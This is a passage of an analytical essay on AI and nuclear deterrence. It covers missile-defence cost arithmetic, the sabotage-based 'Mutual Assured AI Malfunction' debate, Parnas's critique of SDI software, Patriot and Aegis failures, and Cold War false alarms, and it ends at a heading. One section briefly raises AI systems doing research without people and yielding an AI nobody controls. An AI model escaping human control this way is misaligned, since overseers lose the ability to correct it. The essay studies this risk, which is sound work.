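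This example assumes a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one. With a tenfold fall, the interceptor and the missile would each cost $1 million.

Even a tenfold fall in costs is ambitious. According to Pimpale's analysis of their accounts, the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of production.

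That could happen, because much of the production cost pays for engineers' time. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But even if AI brought the price down to the cost of the parts, it would fall by much less than a factor of a hundred.

The bigger problem with the example is that most interceptors in orbit are out of reach when a missile launches. The Congressional Budget Office's design needs 390 satellites for each one in reach. At $100,000 each, those 390 satellites would cost $39 million. The defender would spend $39 for each dollar the attacker spent on a $1 million missile, worse than the ten-to-one ratio Pimpale started with.

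But intercontinental missiles cost much more than $1 million. The American Physical Society estimates about $20 million each, and $200 million is a generous upper figure. If satellites cost $100,000 each, the defender would spend about $2 for every dollar the attacker spent on $20 million missiles, but only 20 cents for every dollar spent on $200 million missiles.

The table also uses real cost estimates for the interceptors. A satellite costs about $22 million and lasts five years, and a ground-based interceptor costs about $70 million. In the table, the defender either keeps two satellites in reach of each missile for 20 years or fires four ground-based interceptors at each object that might be a warhead.

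| What it takes to engage one more missile | Today's prices | After a tenfold fall | After a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | $69 billion | $6.9 billion | $690 million |
| Ground-based interceptors, if the missile carries one warhead and no decoys | $280 million | $28 million | $2.8 million |
| Ground-based interceptors, if it also carries ten convincing balloons | $3.1 billion | $310 million | $31 million |

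Even if their cost fell a hundredfold, interceptors in orbit would still cost more than a $200 million missile. Ground-based interceptors are much more cost-effective because they don't circle the Earth. If their cost fell tenfold, they would cost only slightly more than a $20 million missile without decoys, but 15 times as much as the missile if it carried ten convincing decoy balloons. AI that could tell warheads from balloons might therefore save the defender about as much money as AI that made interceptors ten times cheaper.

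After a first strike, the attacker's defences only have to stop the missiles that survived. If the strike destroys 85 percent of a rival's missiles, the rival has to build nearly seven more for one to survive, which costs about $133 million at $20 million each. If the strike destroys 98 percent, the rival has to build 50, at a cost of $1 billion. After a hundredfold fall in price, even interceptors in orbit would be cheaper than that, although the attacker would also have to pay for the weapons that destroyed the other 49 missiles. Pimpale's reversal therefore depends at least as much on how many missiles the attacker can find as on what an interceptor costs. A rival could also restore its deterrent by hiding its missiles better, without building any more.

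The leading country would also have to stay ahead for years. If its rival got similar AI, both countries' costs would fall and the ratio would return to where it started. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney think China is only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. Putting tens of thousands of satellites in orbit would take much longer than six months.

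### Fear of a lead that may not exist

A government may act as if its rival could disarm it even when the rival can't. In Schelling's model, the rival's potential gain from striking first determines how much fear the government can tolerate. But the government has to guess that gain and may guess wrong.

People are more likely to misjudge a technology when it is new. Horowitz describes an early "hype" period, when people think a technology works better than it does. The leading country might then trust a system that can't find every launcher, and its rival might be terrified of the same system. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought AI was more likely to seem to improve counterforce attacks than to actually improve them.

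The rival also can't easily check what the leading country can do. It would notice thousands of new satellites and have years to respond to them. But if the leading country used better AI to analyse pictures it already collected, Winter-Levy thinks its rivals might never know. So the improvements that could arrive fastest are also the hardest to see, and the leading country would have no good way to prove that it hadn't made them.

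Pimpale expects frightened countries to build more weapons, give their leaders less time to decide, rely more on launch on warning, and target their rivals' satellites and chip industries. They could do some of this long before the mid-2030s. Suppose a country adopts launch on warning because it fears AI, and this adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidental nuclear war each year. Over ten years, the added risk is about 1 percent, even if its rival never becomes able to find its submarines.

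Milder precautions can also be dangerous. A launcher that drives faster is harder to hit but more likely to crash. If a government fears that an attack will cut it off from its forces, it may let junior officers launch missiles without new orders.

A country that expects to lose its deterrent could start a war to prevent that loss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think this is especially likely if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. An American president could promise restraint, but Russia and China would have little reason to believe that the next president would keep it.

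A commentary published by LawAI presents a dilemma for people who want their country to win the AI race so that it can dominate the world. If advanced AI can't defeat nuclear deterrence, the winner won't dominate the world. If it can defeat deterrence, other countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, whichever country is ahead.

### What the weaker country can do

A threatened country could respond by building more weapons. Pimpale thinks this would work at first, but that a country with much better AI might eventually be able to destroy or intercept each new missile for less than it cost to build. Lieber and Press conclude that cutting nuclear arsenals leaves an attacker with fewer targets and does nothing to limit the sensors, conventional missiles and defences that threaten the remaining weapons.

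Pimpale suggests that a better treaty might also cap surveillance satellites, interceptors, or the computing power used for military research, but doubts that the leading country would agree to give up its advantage. That country would still gain something, because a rival that feels safe has less reason to launch on warning. Other countries could count satellites fairly easily, but computing power is harder to monitor.

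Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to AI chips to prove how the chips have been used. Two countries that distrust each other could each design a processor, and the chip would shut down if the two gave different results. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of chips. Testing one in 1,000 would give them a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 chips that had been tampered with. But this would require an international body with access to chip factories, and a country that feared it would soon lose its deterrent might not want to wait for one to be set up.

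### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The weaker country could instead try to hold back the leader's AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that if a country made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

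Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja set out the reasoning more fully in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that if only one country had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that defeated nuclear deterrence, and its rivals couldn't trust it not to use them. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. This could quickly turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, or produce an AI that nobody controls.

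Rivals also have the means to stop a country from gaining such a lead. The most advanced AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to agree on which projects are unacceptable, to respond to those projects in gradually more serious steps, and to let others verify what they are doing.

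Like MAD, MAIM leaves each country vulnerable, and that vulnerability is supposed to keep everyone cautious. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that would look like a drastic escalation, much as critics of missile defence advise against building a large shield. A government would have trouble justifying this to voters, and a data centre that foreign saboteurs can reach may also be easier for criminals to rob.

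MAIM differs from MAD in timing, because a country attacks before its rival has done anything except build AI, rather than retaliating after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore think critics are wrong to judge it by MAD's requirements. For example, sabotage can delay a project even if nobody knows who did it. That is true, but the victim might take revenge on the wrong country.

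Sabotage of an AI project is also a much smaller punishment than nuclear retaliation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a country loses about as much by stopping its AI project voluntarily as by having someone else destroy it. Suppose a government thinks it has a 30 percent chance of finishing before its rivals sabotage the project. Giving up would reduce that chance to zero, so it might as well try. Under MAD, by contrast, a country that tries to disarm its rival and fails loses its cities, and it can avoid this by not attacking.

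Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can help even if they don't stop the project. A country that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection, which slows its research, and it may choose less provocative methods. If it continues anyway, its rivals will know that it is hostile and can justify stronger measures. But the deterrent then depends on the threat of those measures, and perhaps of war.

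Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a threat would be credible. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to risk that response to prevent a danger that might never arrive. Its leaders might prefer the unknown consequences of losing an AI race to the known consequences of a nuclear war.

A missile launch is also much easier to recognise than a bid for dominance. Wildeford and Delaney expect a "salami slicing" problem, in which a country approaches superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that full automation of AI research would be a clear enough line, and that deterrence can work even when the line is vague. For example, no rival has tried to find out how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response.

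But rivals would still have to notice each other's progress, and Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this would be harder than MAIM assumes. A company could automate its research one task at a time, and the data centre would look the same from outside. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis suggests that the final stage could take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

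Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of their proposals for talks and inspections, which could help even if threats of sabotage deterred no one. It is a weaker defence of the threats, because a country that can't see what its rival is doing may sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. They present MAIM as a way to get through the dangerous years before countries can verify each other's AI projects, and describe research on verification as promising but early.

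## Can a defence never tested in war be left to run itself?

On 28 June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon panel advising Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on the computers that would run its battles, because he thought nobody could write software for this job that anyone would have good reason to trust. He had no objection to defence research and had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft.

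Parnas's doubts matter even more if Golden Dome's software is to fire without waiting for a person. The software could let a warhead through, which was his main worry, or shoot at something harmless.

### Why Parnas resigned

Parnas gave his reasons in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), which begin with how software differs from older kinds of engineering. If a bridge can hold a 10-tonne lorry and a 20-tonne one, it can almost certainly hold a 15-tonne one, because small changes in the load cause small changes in the strain. But a program can handle the numbers 10 and 20 correctly and crash at 15. Large programs also have far too many possible states to test them all.

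Most software becomes fairly reliable because people use it, find the faults and fix them. Parnas argued that a defence against nuclear missiles could not go through this process.

Programmers would have to guess what they were defending against. Software that recognises warheads depends on assumptions about how warheads and decoys behave, and the enemy could change that behaviour on the day of the attack. The enemy would also attack the defence's sensors, computers and communications, so the programmers could not know which parts would still work.

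Testing the whole system under realistic conditions would take a nuclear war, so nobody could find the wrong guesses that way. Parnas pointed out that even minor changes to the software in a military aircraft require flight tests, and that faults still turn up in combat.

In an ordinary war, programmers can fix those faults. The US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. But a nuclear attack would be over before anyone could work out what had gone wrong.

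Parnas concluded that the country could never be confident the software would work, even if it happened to be perfect. A government that doubted its shield would keep its ability to retaliate, and its rival would do the same, so the shield could not replace deterrence.

In one of the essays, Parnas explains why he didn't expect artificial intelligence to help. In 1985 "AI" often meant expert systems, which programmers built by asking human experts for their rules of thumb and turning these into code. Parnas found that the rules were inconsistent and incomplete, and that programmers added new ones whenever the program met a case it couldn't handle. As a result, nobody could predict when the program would fail. He also asked whether any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, because if nobody could, programmers would have no expert to copy.

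That objection doesn't apply to modern machine learning, which can outperform every human expert, though it still needs examples of the enemy's decoys.

### The replies

Parnas's former panel, the Eastport Study Group, published its conclusions in *Summer Study 1985* (December 1985). It agreed with Parnas that the software would contain errors, that nobody could test the full system, and that neither AI nor mathematical proof would be enough by itself. It also criticised contractors who had designed the weapons first and planned to add the software later. But it thought the software would be feasible within several years if engineers designed the rest of the system to keep the software simple.

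The panel recommended splitting the defence into small battle groups of satellites. Each group would track and shoot at the missiles near it, and would send only a summary to higher levels of command. Because the groups would not coordinate closely, two of them might fire at the same missile. The panel's early simulations suggested that this would require about 20 percent more shots. But the software would be much simpler, and engineers could test one group and infer how the rest would perform. People would still have to authorise the weapons, and could arm some groups and not others.

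If the Congressional Budget Office's version of Golden Dome needed 20 percent more satellites, the extra 1,560 would cost about $34 billion every five years. That might be worth paying to avoid a system in which one fault could stop everything.

The more serious problem is that separate groups can still fail together. On 15 January 1990 a faulty update brought down much of AT&T's long-distance telephone network, and the company took nine hours to restore normal service. When a switch recovered from a minor problem, it sent its neighbours a message that could crash them, and when they recovered they could crash others in the same way. The network had 114 switches, but they all ran the same program, so they shared the fault.

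The Eastport Study Group wanted different companies to supply different groups, so that they wouldn't share the same errors. But separately written programs can still fail on the same cases, which limits the benefit. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write software for a simple imaginary missile defence. More than one program failed on 1,255 of a million test cases, far more than if the failures had been independent. Modern AI models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time in one set of tests.

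John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", rejected Parnas's argument more completely. His computer files contain several draft rebuttals from 1985, labelled with his initials. One of them, *Computing for SDI* (JMC, 1985), denies that any law of computer science prevents people from making a complex program reliable without testing it in war. It argues that programmers could simulate attacks harsher than real ones and prove mathematically that parts of the code were correct. It adds that the enemy would also need complicated software to get through the defence, and would have trouble testing that software.

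McCarthy's best example was AT&T's electronic switching program, which worked when the company turned it on, though nobody had tested it from end to end. Five years later AT&T's network failed, but it had worked well for most of that time. That record would be excellent for a defence, except that an enemy could choose when the defence failed.

In *Statement on SDI* (JMC, August 1985), McCarthy accuses colleagues of exaggerating their expertise to support a political cause. He was partly right, because Parnas showed that the software would be extremely hard to trust, not that it couldn't work. A December draft of the statement (JMC, 1985) adds that hardware had caused far more failures than software in the space programme. McCarthy admits that this is only an impression from reading newspapers and says somebody should do a survey.

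*SDI* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, came closer to Parnas's view. It found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war, and defined catastrophic failure as a drop in performance of at least 90 percent. The agency noted that the telephone network had become highly dependable only after years of use and repair. SDI officials replied that the military had also deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis air defence system without testing either completely.

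The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) calls it a double standard to distrust a defence because it has never been tested in war, since the United States relies on nuclear forces it has never tested in a full-scale attack. The point about testing is fair, but a country can still devastate its enemy if only a tenth of its missiles work, whereas it would stop little of a large attack if only a tenth of its interceptors did.

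The two sides also had different goals. According to Adams's 1990 thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Parnas took Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete literally. Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport Study Group, thought any progress towards a defence would be a major accomplishment. McCarthy wrote that "perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect".

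McCarthy was right about a limited defence, which can disrupt a small attack without being very reliable. Parnas's argument is much stronger against a defence meant to replace retaliation, so it is a good reason to doubt Trump's promise of protection "close to 100%" but a weaker objection to Guetlein's first stage.

In 1985, neither side had much evidence about how automated defences behave in war. There is more now, though none of it comes from a nuclear attack.

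### A third of a second

The American Patriot system uses a radar, a computer and missile launchers to defend an area from air attack. Its designers expected crews to use it against Soviet aircraft in Europe and move it every few hours. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army left it running in one place for days and used it against Iraq's Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft.

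Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds with slightly too little precision. Each count added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours, the clock was off by 0.34 seconds, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency. The radar used the time to predict where a missile would appear next, so by then it was searching 687 metres from the right place.

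On 25 February 1991 a missile-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, which had been running for more than 100 hours, failed to track a Scud. The missile hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans.

The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the radar's search area had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. At that rate, the system would lose its targets after about 20 hours unless its operators restarted the computer, which took about a minute and a half. Army officials didn't calculate this limit because they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for so long. They finished a software fix on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant.

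The fix reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO also found that American commanders chose not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis found the fault by using these recorders.

Parnas had warned about almost exactly this. The enemy and the conditions differed from what the designers had expected, and the fault appeared only in use. Engineers changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict, but in a nuclear war they would not have had time for even one change.

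### The safeguard that fired

Patriot did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and stopped eight and probably the ninth. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people.

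The Army psychologist John Hawley had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, the missile defence the United States built in North Dakota in the 1970s. Safeguard's designers expected it to fight a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost anything coming towards it would be hostile. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also flew.

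In the first incident, Patriot misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. The equipment that should have identified the plane as friendly worked very poorly in that war, as it had in many exercises. The crew trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do.

Commanders then tried to give people a chance to check targets before Patriot fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. A few days later, electronic interference made a nonexistent missile appear on the radar. An officer ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

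A human was in the loop in this case, but the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do. The Army's investigators recommended a reprimand for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were friendly fire. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. When nearly every aircraft in the sky is friendly, a system can identify almost all of them correctly and still fire a large share of its shots at friendly ones.

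The Army's first reaction was to reduce the automation. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a 2003 briefing that recommended running Patriots manually. The Air Force stopped crews from firing without its permission. Hawley notes that missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending.

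Hawley became less optimistic about supervised automation as he learned more about it. A general asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at staying alert in these conditions, and that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system autonomous in practice. One of the Army's investigators later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003 in his 1992 paper on the dangers of automation in air defence.

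### When the machine was right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis system, which could track hundreds of targets. It was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that Iran's military also used.

Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing at an ordinary speed and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members thought they had seen a military code, and somebody reported that the plane was descending towards the ship. The captain fired about seven minutes after take-off.

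The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The investigators blamed stress, and thought the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The false code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left the identification equipment pointing at the airport. The Aegis displays also made the crew's mistake harder to notice, because they gave the plane's altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling.

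In this case, software acting on its own data might not have fired on the airliner, depending on the rules its designers had given it. So having people approve a defence's shots doesn't always make it safer.

People still shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible, which would suggest a pilot's error more than a machine's. An American F-16 went down on 4 December after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to the military, as quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near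 Strait of Hormuz* (2026). *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) notes that the Navy also shot down one of its own fighters in December 2024, while defending ships from Houthi missiles. Investigators have not yet explained how much automation contributed to the 2026 losses.

### Twenty tests in 25 years

Unlike Patriot and Aegis, the existing homeland system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has never been used in combat. It has been tested 20 times since 1999, and 11 of those tests succeeded.

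Most of the failures had simple mechanical causes. A blocked cooling line disabled an interceptor's infrared sensor in January 2000. In July 2000, December 2002 and July 2013, the part meant to hit the target didn't separate from its rocket. In February 2005, a support arm in the silo failed to move out of the way. Software caused the December 2004 failure, when an automatic check with overly strict limits stopped the launch.

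This record supports McCarthy's impression that hardware fails more often than software. But these scripted tests were much easier on the software than a war would be.

The system has hit its target in all four tests since 2014. If it still worked only 55 percent of the time, it would have had about a 9 percent chance of hitting all four, so it has probably improved. But a system that worked 80 percent of the time would have had a 41 percent chance, so the results don't show that it is nearly perfect.

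To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one interception in 100 would fail, the Pentagon would need about 300 test hits in a row. At the testing pace of the past 25 years, that would take about 375 years. The interceptors alone would cost about $21 billion. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks that resembled the tests.

Simulations are much cheaper, and they can include thousands of missiles. The Eastport Study Group proposed feeding simulated attacks into the real system in orbit. This is a good way to find programming errors, and the Heritage Foundation points out that a program can't distinguish a simulated signal from a real one. But the people who write the simulation have to imagine the attack. If they had simulated Patriot before 1991, they would probably have run it for only a few hours, which was too short to expose the fault that appeared after longer use.

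### What has changed since 1985

Parnas expected that he would still be unable to build the system after 20 more years of research. More than 40 years later, some of his reasons have weakened.

He thought engineers needed experience with similar systems before they could build reliable ones, and in 1985 almost no such systems existed. Engineers have since spent decades repairing Patriot, Aegis and other defences after real battles. That experience will help with the parts of Golden Dome that connect existing weapons, but much less with interceptors in orbit, which nobody has ever used.

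AI could also shorten repairs. The Army took five days to write the Patriot fix and another ten to deliver it. An AI system might now write such a fix in minutes and send it to every interceptor. But it would first have to detect the error, which might be hard if the defence was recording hits on decoys as hits on warheads. A repair could also introduce a new error, and Adams cites estimates that this happened 5 to 50 percent of the time. AI may well do better, but nobody would have time to check its work during an attack.

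Whether AI is reliable enough depends on how one measures reliability. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues at Google in November 2026, is a set of 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86 percent when a question counted only if the model got it right every time, including in slightly changed versions. Problems with visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these problems than with text.

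These were general-purpose models, and an interceptor would use a specialised system that might be much more consistent. The gap still matters for missile defence, because in a large attack the system would have to repeat the same task thousands of times under slightly different conditions. Recognising one warhead once in a demonstration reveals little about how many it would recognise in such an attack.

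An enemy would also choose the attacks that are hardest to defend against. Researchers have known for years that small changes to an object can make an AI system misidentify it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such changes on the systems in commercial cars. Some worked every time against certain functions, but most did much worse than earlier laboratory studies had suggested. One likely reason is that many of the cars keep a detected sign in memory, so fooling the camera briefly isn't enough.

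This is moderately good news for a defender, because a trick that works on one system may fail on another, and an enemy can't practise on Golden Dome if it stays secret. But the defender can't practise on the enemy's best decoys either. Carmakers can learn from their mistakes because a car passes thousands of signs every year, while a missile defence might first face clever decoys in its only battle.

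### What a proof can prove

The biggest change may be in mathematical proof, which can show that a program meets its specification on all inputs, not just the ones tested. Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines, and he could not conceive of anyone convincingly proving even a small portion of the SDI software correct.

In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, after around 20 person-years of work. AI can now write long proofs that a computer checks line by line, and has done so for some famous problems in mathematics. It could greatly reduce the work of proving software and extend proofs to much larger programs. Computer checking largely resolves Parnas's worry that long proofs would contain mistakes because only their authors would read them.

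Proving software correct doesn't ensure that its specification, the statement of what the program should do, is adequate. If engineers had set out to prove Patriot's tracking software correct in the 1980s, they might have specified that the radar must look close enough to the target during eight hours of continuous operation, because they expected the battery to move after that. The faulty program would have met that specification, so the proof would have been valid even though the Scud would still have hit the barracks.

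The same is true of an enemy's tricks. A proof could show that the software fires at every object that wobbles and cools in a certain way, but it can't show that real warheads will wobble and cool that way, because that depends on the enemy's engineering.

Proofs would be more useful for preventing wrong shots. Engineers could try to prove that an interceptor never fires without valid authorisation or outside an area that commanders have chosen. Such rules depend much less on guesses about the enemy. They might have prevented the F-18 shot, if someone had thought to specify that making a launcher ready must not also give it permission to fire. But they would not help if a frightened commander authorised the system because of a false alarm.

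### A wrong shot in orbit

Emil Michael's claim that letting a machine fire would be low-risk has a precedent. In 1989 the Heritage Foundation pointed out that an interceptor fired from orbit by mistake would burn up in the atmosphere, so the mistake would be nothing like an accidental nuclear launch.

For Patriot, weighing the harm of a missed missile against that of a mistaken shot seems to favour firing. According to course slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), missing a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. A missed nuclear warhead could kill a million people, while a mistaken shot might destroy an unmanned satellite on its way to orbit or kill three Chinese astronauts.

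If a defence shoots down a harmless rocket by mistake, the rocket's owner might think that a war has begun. Suppose such a mistake has a 1 percent chance of leading to a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. Each mistake then kills a million people on average. If an interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a warhead that would kill a million people, a correct shot saves 800,000 lives on average. Firing therefore saves more lives than it loses only if the chance that the target is really an attack is above about 56 percent. If a mistake has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to that war, the threshold falls to about 1 percent.

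Whether a target passes this test depends on more than the machine's accuracy. Suppose the software recognises every attack and mistakes only one harmless launch in 1,000 for an attack. The table shows how the chance that an alarm is correct depends on how likely an attack was before the launch.

| Situation | Chance that any given launch is an attack | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|
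| Quiet day | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Serious crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| War between nuclear powers | 1 in 10 | 99% |

Michael's argument works well in the last row, where firing is clearly right at either threshold, but on a quiet day 99 out of 100 shots would be mistakes. The world launched more than 250 rockets towards orbit in 2024. A defence that covered all of them and was right 99.9 percent of the time would shoot at a harmless one about every four years.

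The middle row is the hardest because, in a serious crisis, an attack is more likely but a mistaken shot is also more likely to start a war.

Governments could reduce the danger by announcing space launches in advance, as they often do, and the software could ignore any rocket that left from the announced place at the announced time. An attacker could make a false announcement, but relying on this for more than one or two missiles would be risky.

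A large salvo is also much easier to identify than a single missile, because no space programme launches 50 rockets within a minute. A defender could let the software fire automatically at a salvo but require a person to approve any shot at a lone rocket. A lone rocket would usually escape the boost-phase interceptors, but if it turned out to be a missile, the defence could still try to stop it in midcourse. This second attempt would not work against a missile from a submarine close to the coast, which might arrive too soon. An attacker could also exploit the rule by launching missiles one at a time, but the midcourse defence would then have fewer warheads to deal with at once.

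## Machines that warn and advise in a nuclear crisis

A false warning of attack could start a war more directly than an interceptor hitting a harmless rocket, because a leader who believed the warning might order nuclear retaliation. Governments have used computers in warning systems since the Cold War, and these systems have given false warnings several times.

### False alarms from 1979 to 1983

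On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. The same warning appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack.

Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes this. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

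Radar crews helped to expose the error by telling the warning centre that they saw no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. But ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

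A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos.

Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the events of 3 June from declassified documents, which disagree about some of the times. The table follows Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*.

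| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2:27 | Strategic Air Command sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
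| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises it to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior commanders |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert, 33 minutes after the first false display |

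*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), found that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. At one point a display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed. NORAD couldn't see the false numbers because it had no display of the messages it was sending.

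NORAD then ran the same equipment again to find the fault. On 6 June the false missile warnings reappeared, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft a second time. It ended the alert after 17 minutes.

During one of these alarms, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a phone call at 3 a.m. reporting that Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was about a minute from phoning the president when a third call came, reporting that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

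The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a warning satellite apparently mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the exhaust of American missiles. The system reported one launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, could not yet confirm the launches by radar, because Soviet radars could detect American missiles only much later in their flight. He later said he decided within about five minutes that the alarm was false, because the system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

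The common description of Petrov as the man who saved the world may be an exaggeration, since his superiors would also have had to believe the warning and decide to act on it. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at a time when Soviet leaders seriously feared an American attack.

### Would a modern system have done better?

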